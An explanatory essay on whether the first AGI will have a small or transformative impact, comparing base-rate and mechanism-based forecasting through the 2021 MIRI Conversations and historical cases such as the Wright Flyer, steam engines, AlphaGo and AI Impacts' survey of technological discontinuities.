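# Forecasting the first AGI systems: reasoning about intelligence itself or base rates of past technologies

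## What is the dispute about, and what does each side ask a forecaster to do?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work, including science that nobody specifically built it to do. Forecasters disagree about how much change the first AGI system will bring when it starts running, and about what an estimate of that change should be based on.

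Some forecasters look to the history of technology. The first aeroplanes carried almost nothing and the first steam engines did little except pump water, so they think the first AGI will probably be feeble too, with large effects coming after years of further investment. Others think this is the wrong evidence. They accept that the first AGI, like the first aeroplane, may be a prototype, meaning the first working example of a technology, built before the investment that makes it widely useful. But they argue that how much a prototype matters depends on the technology, so the forecast has to come from what people know about intelligence, and the early steam engines are close to irrelevant.

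The answer affects how people should prepare. If the first AGI is a modest step beyond systems that millions of people already use, governments and companies will have had years of practice with machines that are nearly as good, and some safety work can wait until researchers can study those machines. If AI goes from being unable to do original science to doing it at a human level within a year or so, there will be no practice period, and any preparation has to happen beforehand.

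### Two ways to make a forecast

A couple planning a kitchen renovation can estimate how long it will take in two ways. They can add up the time for each job: three days to strip out the old kitchen, a week for plumbing and wiring, a week for the plaster to dry, and ten days for cabinets and tiles, or about four weeks in total. Or they can ask ten neighbours who have had their kitchens done how long the work took. If seven waited more than three months, the couple should probably plan for three months, and they can conclude this without knowing anything about plumbing.

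The ten neighbours are a *reference class*, the set of past cases a forecaster draws on. "Seven in ten took more than three months" is a *base rate*, which is how often something happened across those cases. A *base-rate forecast*, often called the outside view, starts from how similar past cases turned out. Adding up the jobs gives a *mechanism-based forecast*, which starts from how the particular thing works and is commonly called the inside view.

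The two methods fail in different ways. The couple's list omits everything they didn't think of, such as tiles that arrive broken or an electrician who stops answering the phone. The neighbours' figures already include the effects of such problems, without the couple having to identify them. But the neighbours' projects may not be comparable. If the couple only want new cabinet doors, the seven-in-ten figure comes from much bigger projects, and collecting figures from another fifty neighbours would not help.

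Most people forecasting a kitchen renovation would use both methods without worrying much about how to weight them. With AGI, the difficulty is deciding how much weight each method should get. Forecasters can count many past technologies, but none of them was an AGI, and the theory of intelligence that a mechanism-based forecast would need is nowhere near as good as a builder's knowledge of plaster.

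### The exchange of 2021

The best record of the argument is a series of written chats on Discord in the autumn of 2021, hosted by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. Rob Bensinger, a MIRI staff member, lightly edited the logs and posted them as *2021 MIRI Conversations*, leaving in typos, false starts and some visible irritation.

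Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI and Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) did most of the arguing. According to *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*, the other participants included Ajeya Cotra of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Rohin Shah of DeepMind, Carl Shulman of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Richard Ngo of OpenAI. All of them took the prospect of AGI seriously.

Christiano and Yudkowsky began with "takeoff", the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. According to MIRI's index of the logs, Christiano expects a soft takeoff. He thinks the essential technology already exists in systems like GPT-3 (OpenAI's 2020 language model), and that giving it more computing power over the coming decades will increase its impact gradually and predictably. According to the same index, Yudkowsky expects a hard takeoff. He thinks that nobody yet knows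 how to build AGI, that the discovery will probably come as a surprise, and that the result will very quickly be able to save or destroy the world. These summaries come from the institute where Yudkowsky works, but they match what the two men wrote in the logs.

The question of prototypes came up in the logs that the index dates to 22–24 September and 23 September–2 October. Bensinger had asked why the small effects of most inventions should tell anyone much about AGI. Cotra answered by setting out what she took to be Christiano's view, in three steps:

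1. Things certainly do happen for a first time.
2. When they do, they happen at small scale and in poor prototypes. The Wright brothers' Flyer of 1903 was one of her examples, and AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, was another.
3. By the time they have a big effect on the world, a lot of investment and research has gone into them, as with commercial aircraft in the decades after the Wrights first flew at Kitty Hawk.

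She then added that in Christiano's version of the story, the Kitty Hawk moment for world-changing AI has already happened, which changes how the steps apply to AGI. Her candidate was AlexNet, a neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012, and everything in AI since then corresponds to the long, hard work of getting from the Flyer to the airliner. Yudkowsky used the same aeroplane, but for him AGI itself is the Flyer, and AI before AGI corresponds to the history of travel before anybody flew.

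Christiano expects AGI to come out of a large industry, after a run of slightly weaker systems that already matter economically. His argument differs slightly from the popular one, that the first AGI will be weak because the first aeroplane was weak. Someone who shares his expectation is a *gradualist*. A gradualist can accept that the Flyer did something no machine had done before, because the gradualist claim is about quantities that many people are working hard to improve. Cotra's example of such a quantity was cost per mile travelled, which she contrasted with height flown, which almost nobody was trying to increase in 1903.

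### Bensinger's reply

Bensinger agreed that the first AGI systems would be poor by the standards of later ones. But the argument also seemed to need the first AGI to be unimpressive at thinking compared with the AI that came just before it, and he could not see why that would be true. A general law that first versions have small effects would need a physical mechanism behind it, and he knew of none. He thought the effect of a prototype AGI would depend on how general intelligence works, just as the effect of a prototype aircraft depends on the details of flight and the effect of a prototype nuclear bomb depends on chain reactions.

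He advised forecasters on what to do if there is a year in which AI goes from being unable to do "par-human" reasoning in the hard sciences (about as good as a human scientist's) to being able to do it. In that case, he said, they should estimate the impact of the first such systems from what they believe about par-human scientific reasoning, and spend "little or no time" thinking about the first steam engine or the first telescope.

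This depends on what Bensinger meant by AGI. Humans can do biochemistry, materials science and particle physics, although none of these existed in the environment where human brains evolved. Bensinger used "AGI" for an AI that generalises to such fields in a similar way. Other people use it for less, such as a system that can handle most office work, and they could reasonably expect less from the first AGI. Some of the apparent disagreement about prototypes can come from people picturing different machines.

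Shah questioned whether the condition in Bensinger's rule holds for AGI. The rule applies to a change from nothing to something, and Shah asked why AGI would be such a change rather than ordinary AI scaled up more or less continuously. Nobody would expect anything special from the first bridge longer than ten metres. If AI becomes as good as human scientists at one kind of task in one year and at another kind three years later, there is no single year of the kind Bensinger's conditional describes. Shah said he would look at things differently if general intelligence turned out to be qualitatively different from what neural networks do, in the way that nuclear explosives drew on new physics and were not just larger charges of gunpowder, but he was unconvinced that it is.

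### Four claims that are easy to confuse

"The first AGI will be weak" can mean several things, and the participants agreed about some of them.

| Claim | Gradualists | Bensinger and Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|
| The first AGI will be weak compared with later AGI | Agree | Agree |
| The first AGI will be weak in absolute terms, so that running it changes little | Likely for a true first version, going by other technologies | Other technologies are almost no guide to this |
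| The first AGI will be barely better than the AI just before it | Likely | Doubtful |
| Mature AGI will have a small impact | Disagree | Disagree |

Most of the confusion comes from mixing up relative weakness and absolute weakness. Suppose that AGI systems twenty years after the first one are ten thousand times as productive. That ratio would be the same whether the first AGI did the work of one laboratory assistant or of every chemist in Europe. The first nuclear bombs were crude next to later ones, but each could still destroy a city. To conclude that the first AGI will have little effect because it will be crude compared with its successors, a forecaster must also assume that the first versions of different technologies tend to have similarly small effects. Gradualists think past inventions give this assumption some support, while Bensinger thinks they give it almost none.

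Being weak in absolute terms is also different from being barely better than the previous AI, although the two often occur together. If near-AGI systems already do a large share of office work and a fair amount of laboratory work, a slightly better system that meets some definition of AGI would have enormous absolute ability, yet its arrival might go unnoticed. Christiano expects roughly this world.

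In the reverse case, a small group finds a new method, and its system can do original research in any field, which no earlier AI could do at all. But the system needs a month in a huge data centre to match a week's work by one ordinary chemist. It would be a very large step beyond earlier AI and still have very little effect, at least until somebody brought the cost down. Bensinger's argument also allows for this case, because he held that facts about computing and cognition determine how strong the first AGI is, and those facts could mean that it is weak.

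The two sides also tend to measure different things. Bensinger asked how well the first AGI thinks, while Christiano mostly had in mind numbers that people track and pay for. Because of this difference, Christiano expected that Yudkowsky would point to a startling new AI ability, Christiano would answer that it wasn't worth much money, and both would feel confirmed. A system that proves deep theorems and earns nothing would be a high-impact prototype by Bensinger's measure and a low-impact one by Christiano's.

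Nobody in the exchange expected mature AGI to be a minor technology. When Bensinger asked about impact, Cotra pointed out that Christiano agrees AGI's will be very large. Christiano even agrees that AI will eventually cross, in a single day, a gap as wide as the one between chimpanzees and humans. Bensinger replied that he was asking only about AGI's equivalent of the Flyer and its first successors, and didn't dispute the total effect over, say, fifteen years. Anyone who cites the first steam engine to show that AI will never matter much therefore disagrees with both sides, and the example is a poor one because later steam engines had a large impact.

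### What the dispute leaves open

None of this settles when AGI will arrive. MIRI's index lists the argument about dates separately, under an October 2021 dialogue in which Yudkowsky attacks Cotra's "biological anchors" method of forecasting AGI, and a December reply by Holden Karnofsky, who also took part in the chats. Whether a person expects AGI within three years or in forty, they can think that the first one will be a small step or that it will transform the world in a month.

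The two questions are connected in one way. A forecaster can hope to predict AGI's date from a trend if AGI only needs more of what already works, but if it needs an idea that nobody has had yet, there is no trend to use. Yudkowsky accordingly held that it is hard to say how far away AGI is.

A forecaster's view of the first systems also doesn't show how dangerous they think AI is. Christiano said he worried more about AI than about engineered diseases, and that his basic reason for worrying had almost nothing to do with takeoff speed. According to Cotra, Shulman, who argued on the gradualist side here, put the chance of catastrophe higher than Christiano did.

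### What each side wants a forecaster to do

Shah gave the clearest account of the base-rate procedure. The forecaster picks a reference class, counts how often the event of interest occurred in it, and takes that frequency as a starting probability. The forecaster then looks for details about AI that would justify moving away from it. If one technology in twenty made an immediate and very large difference, the starting probability is 5 per cent, which is about where Shah started for AI. He had found no detail that moved him far from it, but said one might turn up.

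Choosing the class and matching it to the question takes more judgement than this description suggests. When *Conversation on technology forecasting and gradualism* appeared on the forum LessWrong, one reader offered a base rate for big jumps from a sample of about 50 technologies. Another objected that the sample counted a jump at any time in a technology's history, whereas the dispute is about a jump at the point where AI becomes AGI. The objector thought the right number for that question would be much lower, before any adjustment for what makes AGI unusual.

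A mechanism-based forecaster starts from human intelligence, the only general intelligence anyone has observed. Human scientific reasoning has had vast effects, so the forecaster asks what would follow from a machine that could do the same, how fast and cheaply it might run, and how close existing systems are to it. Bensinger compared using technology-wide base rates at this stage to walking into a bookshop and worrying that most shops don't sell books. The proportion of all shops that sell books is irrelevant once the customer knows what kind of shop this is. The method requires the forecaster to have some true beliefs about intelligence, and people who have thought about it for years hold incompatible ones.

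Reasoning about mechanisms can favour a weak first AGI, and base rates can favour a strong one. Bensinger said he would find it intelligible if someone studied GPT-3, decided that it was doing what human brains do on a smaller scale, and became a gradualist for that reason. That person would reach Christiano's conclusion by reasoning about mechanisms. Yudkowsky thought that natural selection, humans and AGI belong together, and a person could treat them as a reference class and predict something dramatic. He declined to do so himself because the members differ too much and there are too few of them.

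Bensinger accepted that Shah's form of argument was valid. If new discoveries have rarely had an immediate impact across many fields, there may be some unknown reason for it, and that reason may also apply to AI. But he questioned how much weight to give this argument. He would have understood an estimate of 25 per cent for something like Yudkowsky's scenario, but he couldn't see how anyone reached 5 per cent without a detailed view of how intelligence works.

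## What did the first aeroplanes, the first steam engines and AlphaGo change, and how soon?

People arguing about the first AGI often cite the aeroplane that the Wright brothers flew in 1903, the steam engines of the early eighteenth century, and AlphaGo, which beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016. Cotra used the aeroplane and AlphaGo as examples of things that start small, and Bensinger named the first steam engine as something a forecaster could mostly ignore. Neither went into the history, which matters because the three started small for different reasons and the size of each change depends a good deal on what one measures.

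### The Wright Flyer

On 17 December 1903, near Kitty Hawk, North Carolina, Orville and Wilbur Wright made four flights. The first lasted 12 seconds and covered 120 feet (37 metres). The last, with Wilbur at the controls, lasted 59 seconds and covered 852 feet (260 metres) into a stiff headwind. A gust then rolled the parked machine over and wrecked it, and it never flew again.

The Wrights were the first people to take off under power in a heavier-than-air machine and keep it under control, but their distance of 260 metres was not unusual. Otto Lilienthal had glided about 250 metres in the 1890s, and one of Samuel Langley's unmanned steam-driven models flew most of a mile in 1896. Henri Giffard had travelled about 27 kilometres from Paris in a steam airship in 1852. Langley's full-size aircraft fell into the Potomac nine days before the Wrights succeeded.

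A chart of distance flown would therefore show nothing unusual in 1903, but a chart of controlled, powered aeroplane flights would go from zero to four in one morning. When Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky argued about the Flyer in September 2021, Yudkowsky preferred the second view, that the Flyer flew and earlier things didn't. He added that it could be a break with the past without containing any new kind of material. He was right about the materials, since the Wrights used spruce, muslin and bicycle chain, along with a petrol engine that their mechanic built in a few weeks. The new parts were mostly the steering and the propellers, which they had worked out with the help of a home-made wind tunnel.

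The Wrights' aeroplane improved very fast. On 5 October 1905, less than two years after the first flights, Wilbur flew the third version in circles over a field in Ohio for about 39 minutes. He covered 24 miles, roughly 150 times the best distance of 1903.

The Wright brothers took longer to find buyers. The US War Department turned them away in 1905, and they stopped flying until the spring of 1908 while they looked for a customer. The Army bought its first aeroplane in 1909, for $30,000. Italian pilots scouted and dropped small bombs in Libya in 1911, and by the end of the First World War the Royal Air Force had more than 20,000 aircraft. The first scheduled airline opened in Florida on 1 January 1914, carried one passenger at a time across Tampa Bay, and closed after about four months. Daily flights between London and Paris began in 1919. The Douglas DC-3, which entered service in 1936,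 was one of the first airliners that could make money from passengers without a mail subsidy. More people crossed the Atlantic by sea than by air until the late 1950s.

The aeroplane mattered to armies after a bit more than a decade, to airline shareholders after three decades, and to ordinary travellers after about five. Cotra said Christiano's view predicts this lag. Christiano gave his own reason for it in an earlier chat with Cotra and Yudkowsky on 20 and 21 September. He said that somebody has to make the Flyer much better before it is important, and that it turns into an industry as it improves. He thought this was also why so few people had been working on flight.

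The Flyer's low power could also explain the weak start, without reference to other inventions. Its engine gave about 12 horsepower, and the machine weighed some 340 kilograms with its pilot, so it could barely lift one man. An engineer who knew those numbers could have predicted in 1903 that this aircraft would carry no freight, which is the kind of forecast Bensinger recommends. The same engineer would have found it much harder to predict the next fifteen years. By 1918 American factories were making 400-horsepower aircraft engines in large numbers, largely because of the world war.

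### Savery, Newcomen and Watt

The steam engine has no agreed first version. The essay *Why wasn't the steam engine invented earlier* traces the use of heat for mechanical work back through several centuries of devices, including a mill for rolling hot metal bars, drawn by Giovanni Branca in 1629, that was to run on smoke from a blacksmith's forge. In 1698 Thomas Savery patented a steam pump that had no piston. The operator filled a vessel with steam and cooled it to create a partial vacuum, which sucked water up from below, and then let in more steam to push the water higher. Suction can't raise water more than about 30 feet, and the boilers of the day couldn't safely hold the pressure needed to push it much further, so the pump was little use in a deep mine.

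In 1712 Thomas Newcomen set up an engine at a coal mine near Dudley. Its piston worked pumps at the bottom of the shaft through a big rocking beam. It made about 12 strokes a minute, each raising about 10 gallons from around 150 feet down, which is between 5 and 6 horsepower. Mine owners had used teams of horses for this. Unlike the Wrights, Newcomen had customers from the beginning, and about a hundred of his engines were at work by 1733, when the patent ran out.

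These customers had very cheap coal, though. *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2003) gives about 30 pounds of coal per horsepower for engines of Newcomen's type. (The paper gives this figure per year, which must be a slip for per hour.) At that rate, the engines turned less than one per cent of the coal's energy into work. This hardly mattered at a coal mine, which had heaps of small coal that nobody would buy, but in most other places a water wheel was cheaper.

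James Watt's engine, patented in 1769, condensed the steam in a separate vessel so that the cylinder could stay hot, which cut coal use to 12.5 pounds per horsepower-hour. High-pressure engines cut this to 5 pounds by the middle of the nineteenth century and 2 pounds by the early twentieth. Richard Trevithick ran a steam locomotive on rails in Wales in 1804, but its weight broke them. The Liverpool and Manchester Railway, which Crafts treats as the first major scheme, opened in 1830, 118 years after Newcomen's engine at Dudley.

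To find out when all this affected the British economy, Crafts used growth accounting, which divides the growth of output per worker among its sources. For steam, he counted the extra steam equipment each worker had and the fall in the cost of steam power and rail transport. The middle column below gives his results, and the last column shows them compounded.

| Period | Steam's contribution to growth in output per worker (% a year) | Total over the period (%) |
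|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | 0.4 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 | 0.6 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.20 | 4.1 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.38 | 7.9 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.21 | 8.8 |

In the seventy years to 1830, the period usually called the industrial revolution, steam raised output per worker by only about one per cent in total, because so little of it was in use. In 1760, nearly half a century after the Dudley engine, Britain had about 5,000 horsepower from steam, 70,000 from water and 10,000 from wind. Steam did not match water until 1830. In a typical Lancashire mill, the annual cost of one steam horsepower was £20.40 in both 1800 and 1830, then fell to £8 by 1870 and £4 by 1910.

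Railways accounted for more than two-thirds of steam's contribution in 1850–1870. Steam therefore had its largest effect through a use that was impossible for Newcomen's engine, which was stationary and about the size of a house.

Crafts's figures leave out spillovers, the gains steam made possible elsewhere in the economy that don't appear as cheaper power. He thinks spillovers were negligible before 1850, partly because inventors had developed the main advances in textile machinery for other sources of power. They may have been larger after 1850, which would make the late peak more pronounced. The journal version, *Steam as a general purpose technology* (Crafts, 2004), also finds little contribution before 1830 and places the peak about a hundred years after Watt.

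### What gradualists can take from steam

Steam is probably the best single case for gradualism. Engines kept improving for more than a century and were used for more and more kinds of work, and the economic effects came late and slowly.

The first steam engines were wasteful and limited because they lacked important ideas, but they still worked. Savery's pump had no piston, and it pumped water, though badly. Newcomen's engine lacked the separate condenser, high pressure and any theory of heat, but it was still worth buying for many mine owners. This is also evidence against picturing AI before AGI as an engine that is 95 per cent complete and does no work until somebody fits the last part. It doesn't settle whether general intelligence has some component without which nothing useful happens.

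The length of the delay is less informative than it looks, because it depends on the starting point. In the 2003 paper, Crafts puts the lag at about 80 years from Watt's engine. Starting from Newcomen's engine adds 57 years, and starting from Savery's adds another 14. Someone can get the lag they want by counting from an early, useless ancestor or from the first version that worked well. Forecasters have the same choice of starting points for AI.

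Crafts also argues that steam was slow because people took a long time to understand what it could do, at a time when science and engineering were primitive. Boilermakers couldn't build reliable high-pressure boilers cheaply enough for textile mills until the 1840s, and physicists only explained why high pressure saved fuel around 1850. Later technologies could draw on better science and engineering. Electricity gave American growth its main boost about 40 years after the first commercial power stations, according to the work Crafts cites. Computers and telecommunications added 0.68 percentage points a year to American productivity growth between 1974 and 1990, more than steam ever added in Britain. If the delay depends on how much science and industry already exists, a forecaster shouldn't apply steam's 80 years to AI, or even electricity's 40.

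### AlphaGo

Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. If one player is weaker, that player starts with extra stones on the board, and Go players commonly describe a gap in strength by the number of extra stones that would make the game even.

Computers were poor at Go for decades. The best programs before AlphaGo relied on Monte Carlo tree search, which plays out thousands of games from the current position, largely at random, and explores the more successful moves further. In 2012 and 2013 such programs beat strong professionals, but only with a head start of four stones.

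DeepMind kept the tree search and added neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples. One network proposed promising moves, and another estimated who was winning. In October 2015 AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, by five games to none. DeepMind announced the win in January 2016. It also reported a tournament in which AlphaGo, running on a single machine, won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs. When Crazy Stone, one of the strongest of those programs, had a four-stone head start, AlphaGo still won 77 per cent of their games. In March 2016 an improved version beat Lee Sedol, who had been among the best players in the world for more than a decade, by four games to one.

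AlphaGo was a very different kind of prototype from the Flyer. It played better than almost any human in its first public performance, and within six months hardly anyone was left who could test it. But it earned almost no money. The $1 million prize for the match against Lee went to charity, and DeepMind retired AlphaGo from competition in May 2017, after it had beaten the world number one, Ke Jie. Only Go players have a direct use for a superhuman Go program, and they now train with free ones built on similar methods.

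AlphaGo's successor AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind published in October 2017, learned without any human games and won all 100 games against the version that had played Lee Sedol. A couple of months later, AlphaZero learned chess and the Japanese game shogi as well. In 2023 a system that DeepMind derived from AlphaZero found faster routines for sorting short lists, and programmers added them to a widely used software library. Still, it is hard to point to an industry that exists because of AlphaGo. The large AI businesses of the 2020s sell language models, which came mainly from a different line of research.

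### Was AlphaGo a jump?

Christiano thought that Yudkowsky overestimated the jump AlphaGo made, and in the chat of 21 September he tried to work out its size. Go programs had gained about one stone a year from 1980 to 2015. In 2012 they played at about the level of a 4- or 5-dan amateur, which is a strong club player. By DeepMind's figures, the AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui four years or so later was 4 to 5 stones stronger than the 2012 programs, and about one of those stones came from running it on more hardware. The old trend would have added about four stones in that time, so this first version was close to the trend. It was also only one or two stones weaker than the best humans, so beating them wasn't a large further step.

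He accepted that this understated DeepMind's achievement, because AlphaGo was still improving rapidly, so he repeated the calculation for DeepMind's 2017 system. He called it AlphaZero, but his figures are from DeepMind's paper on AlphaGo Zero. It was about another 8 stones stronger, and at first he estimated that it was about five years ahead of its nearest competition.

Yudkowsky didn't trust handicap stones as a measure of progress in Go. He thought the obvious measure was Elo, the rating scale used in chess, on which a player with a 200-point lead wins about three games in four. When someone switches to another unit after the event, he said, an obvious worry is that they have searched for one that makes the past look predictable. His own sense of the game was that going from the level of a 5-dan amateur to that of a top professional in four years was an enormous leap.

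Christiano replied that he had derived his stones from Elo ratings, at 230 points per stone, and redid the calculation in Elo, the measure Yudkowsky had asked for. The old trend was about 200 points a year. The 2017 system was about 3,200 points above the programs of 2012, which is 16 years of progress at that rate. It took only five years, so the system was 11 years early. Extra hardware accounted for at least two of those years, and ratings based on a program's games against itself tend to exaggerate differences at the top. In a later edit, Christiano settled on about 10 years, which was somewhat closer to Yudkowsky's view, and conceded that this was "a lot bigger than 5".

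Christiano had a good reply to the charge of hindsight, at least for this graph, which dated from 2014, before AlphaGo existed. The complaint that nobody had drawn the trend beforehand applies better to the trend in the strength of Go players based on neural networks. A few days later, Christiano himself imagined an argument about this trend and AlphaGo Zero. He would say that AlphaGo Zero wasn't really above the deep-learning trend "if you run it backwards", and Yudkowsky would object that nobody had been measuring that trend. Christiano would answer that nobody had bothered because neural networks had been worse at Go than the traditional programs until about two years earlier, and winning at Go wasn't worth a huge effort.

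This explanation may well be correct, but it would have been of limited help to a forecaster in 2014, who would have had to know which neglected curve to watch. One hint came late that year, when a team that included DeepMind researchers reported a neural network that beat a simple Go program in 97 per cent of games without looking ahead. Somebody who saw that result and thought of combining the network with tree search could have predicted AlphaGo fairly well by thinking about how Go programs work.

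Scott Alexander, in his summary of the debate, *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, sided with Yudkowsky on this example and called AlphaGo a discontinuous improvement on earlier Go engines. He also passed on an argument from the writer Gwern that weakens the trend-based account even where the trend gave the right answer. Progress in tree search had stalled, and as late as 2021 programs that used it alone were nowhere near human champions. The trend continued because a new method arrived in time. A forecaster who extended the trend in 2014 would have been right, but could not have known that a new method was coming.

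People disagree partly because some ask whether the technology improved smoothly and others ask whether its performance did. The notes collected under *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff* include the remark that AlphaGo had plenty of incremental precursors as AI technology, but that these would not have formed a smooth line on a graph of Go-playing ability. The notes also include questions about progress inside DeepMind, such as how many designs the team tried and how good the second-best one was. If DeepMind built a string of steadily better versions that outsiders never saw, then AlphaGo seemed sudden partly because of when DeepMind published its results. The public could likewise be surprised by an AGI system whose developers had watched it improve for a year.

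I would not want to call the argument a draw, because on the narrow factual point the two men ended up fairly close.

The first AlphaGo was roughly on the old trend, and its 2017 descendant was about a decade ahead of it. The dispute is over how much AI research in general resembles computer Go. Christiano stressed that people had invested extremely little in playing better Go and that AlphaGo took far more engineering than any previous attempt, so it isn't surprising that the biggest team won by a wide margin. He expects such margins to shrink as a field becomes more crowded and valuable. But he also said that if AI's ability to improve AI develops the way AlphaZero did, it will happen extremely fast.

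He resisted crediting AlphaGo's success to one clever idea, because DeepMind had added neural networks to existing Go algorithms in nearly the most straightforward way. He would have been more surprised if AlphaZero had worked and AlphaGo hadn't, and if the result had been something important, such as a much better programmer.

### Why they started small

None of the three prototypes did much for the economy in its first ten years, but the reasons differ. The Flyer flew poorly, and Newcomen's engine was good enough for coal mines but burned too much coal for nearly everything else. Flying and driving machinery were both valuable tasks, and the inventors' successors spent decades building machines that could do them well and cheaply. AlphaGo was already superb at Go, but playing Go has very little economic value, so ten more years of improving its play would have added almost nothing. Its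 methods became useful only when researchers applied them to other problems.

A lack of infrastructure also held back aeroplanes and locomotives, and improving the prototypes alone wouldn't have supplied it. Aeroplanes needed airfields, and locomotives needed track that didn't break under them. By 1855 the British had invested the equivalent of 30 per cent of a year's national output in their railways.

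AlphaGo was unimportant because it could only play Go, whereas an AGI could do most of the intellectual work people pay for. An AGI could still be unimportant if it were too expensive to run, like Newcomen's steam engine, which burned 30 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour. If it needed a huge data centre to do one chemist's work, only a few customers with unusual needs would run it. How likely that is depends on what the computation costs and how quickly that cost falls, and the price of steam power in Lancashire is a poor guide to either.

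These three cases don't give a forecaster a base rate, even though all of them started small, because they weren't chosen at random. The Flyer and Newcomen's engine are famous because flight and steam power eventually became enormous, and AlphaGo is famous largely because it surprised people. Yudkowsky suspected that people who like smooth graphs look for industries that have them. Christiano answered that his side had looked at all the examples it could find, and that claim rests on a much longer list of technologies than these three.

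## How often has a new technology jumped far ahead of its past trend?

AI Impacts (2015), a research group that studies how AI might develop, compiled a much longer list. It collected historical records for 38 measures of technology, from the height of buildings to the strength of chess programs, and looked for *discontinuities*, which are jumps equal to many years of progress at the earlier rate. Katja Grace, Rick Korzekwa, Asya Bergal and Daniel Kokotajlo did most of the work, and the group last updated the results in 2021.

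If such jumps are rare, a forecaster has some reason to expect the first AGI to be only slightly better than the AI just before it. The list is less helpful for judging whether the first AGI will be weak in absolute terms.

### How the researchers measured a jump

The researchers collected about ninety suggestions for inventions that might have caused a jump, using Facebook, Quora, a cash bounty and their own searches, including a search of Google Images for abrupt graphs. They then looked for data on something each invention should have changed, as AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* explains. For Eli Whitney's 1793 cotton gin, which removes the seeds from cotton, they used the weight of cotton one worker could clean in a day. They ignored measures that could have been contrived to show a jump, such as one shop's seltzer deliveries to a single street around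 the time a household there found out how cheap seltzer was. They did not start or did not finish investigating about fifty suggestions, often for lack of data.

For each new record, the researchers estimated how fast the measure had been improving and worked out how long the old trend would have taken to get there:

**years ahead of trend = (new record − last record) ÷ past progress per year − years since the last record**

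*Description vs simulated prediction* (Korzekwa, 2020) describes a jump in the length of suspension bridges. From 1826 to 1929, the longest span grew from 176 to 564 metres, or 3.8 metres a year. In 1931, the George Washington Bridge in New York beat the record by more than 500 metres, an increase that would have taken about 132 years at that rate. The previous record was two years old, so the bridge was about 130 years ahead of the trend.

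For technologies that grow by a roughly constant percentage instead of a constant amount, the researchers extended an exponential curve, which amounts to using logarithms of the records in the same formula. They subtracted the years that had actually passed, so a measure that stalled for a century and then returned to its old trend all at once would not count as a jump.

The researchers called a jump "substantial" if it was at least ten years ahead of the past trend and "large" if it was at least a hundred years ahead. They called it "robust" if one of them judged that it clearly broke with an established trend, which excluded many apparent jumps in sparse or erratic data. For example, they didn't count the jump in book production after the invention of printing as robust, because they had figures only every fifty or a hundred years, and the figures for nearby centuries varied nearly as much.

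### Crossing the Atlantic

Until the end of the First World War, the fastest way to cross the Atlantic was by ship, and passenger liners had been getting gradually faster for about eighty years. In June 1919 John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew non-stop from Newfoundland to Ireland in a converted bomber. They took about 16 hours and averaged 106 knots (about 120 miles per hour), roughly four times the liners' record. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic passenger travel* (2019) calculates that the flight was 351 years ahead of the trend.

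Aeroplanes hadn't suddenly become fast in 1919, though. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) gives the Wright brothers' Flyer a top speed of about 30 miles per hour in 1903, roughly the average speed of the record liner in 1909. If the Flyer could have kept this up across an ocean, it would have been about six years ahead of the ships, too little to count as a jump. Even that overstates its lead, because it compares the Flyer's top speed with a ship's average over thousands of miles.

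The Flyer couldn't compete for the Atlantic record because it could fly only hundreds of feet and the crossing is about 1,600 miles. Over the next sixteen years aircraft gained speed much faster than ships did, but this didn't affect the record because they still couldn't fly the whole way. When they finally could, the record jumped in one day to reflect all the speed they had gained since 1903.

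Steady progress on one measure, in this case range, can therefore produce a jump on another. For this to happen, a threshold must keep the new technology out of the records while it improves faster than the old one.

Intercontinental missiles are a more extreme case. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, like a thrown stone, so it can't cross an ocean unless it reaches a very high speed. Grace estimates the minimum at about 7,000 knots for the shortest Atlantic crossing. An aeroplane had set the crossing record of 288 knots in 1945, so the first missile with enough range was certain to break it by a huge margin. The Soviet R-7 of 1957, at about 10,000 knots, was roughly 500 years ahead of the trend. Someone following the progress of rockets could have predicted this jump.

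AI may well have thresholds of the same kind. Suppose a program makes fatal mistakes at random, once every 40 hours on average. It will complete a 160-hour research project about 2 per cent of the time. If its developers halve the rate of mistakes four times, it will succeed about 78 per cent of the time. The share of projects completed would stay near zero and then rise steeply, even though the rate of mistakes fell steadily throughout.

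### What the researchers found

They found ten events that caused large, robust jumps. For two of them, the table gives only a lower limit on the jump's size, which is the minimum that counts as "large".

| Year | Event | What jumped | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| c. 2650 BC | Pyramid of Djoser, Egypt | Height of the tallest structure | More than 100 |
| 1858 | *Great Eastern*, a British steamship | Size of ships | About 400 |
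| 1858 | First transatlantic telegraph cable | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| 1866 | Second working transatlantic cable | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| 1918 | Paris Gun, a German long-range gun | Altitude reached by a man-made object | 227 |
| 1919 | First non-stop transatlantic flight | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
| 1931 | George Washington Bridge | Longest bridge span | More than 100 |
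| 1945 | First nuclear weapons | Explosive force per kilogram | About 7,000 |
| 1957 | First intercontinental missile | Speed of delivering a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| 1987 | A ceramic superconductor | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

Twelve of the 38 measures, or 32 per cent, had at least one large robust jump. Such jumps made up 1.4 per cent of new data points. On average, each measure had about one per thousand years.

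These percentages measure different things. Many of the records run for centuries, so a measure can have a jump at some time and still have almost no chance of one in any particular year. Before considering anything specific to AI, AI Impacts took the chance of a particular jump on the way to AGI to be "quite low". But jumps accounted for more of the progress than their rarity suggests, with an average of 14 per cent of a measure's total progress coming in large robust jumps.

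The researchers found large jumps much more often in features of a product, such as the size of a ship or the firing rate of a gun, than in measures of how well a product does its main job. Of the 16 product features, 11 had at least one large jump, while none of the six measures of product performance did. These counts include large jumps that the researchers didn't judge to be robust. Only three measures came close to measuring the value of an activity minus its costs, and those had no jumps of any size.

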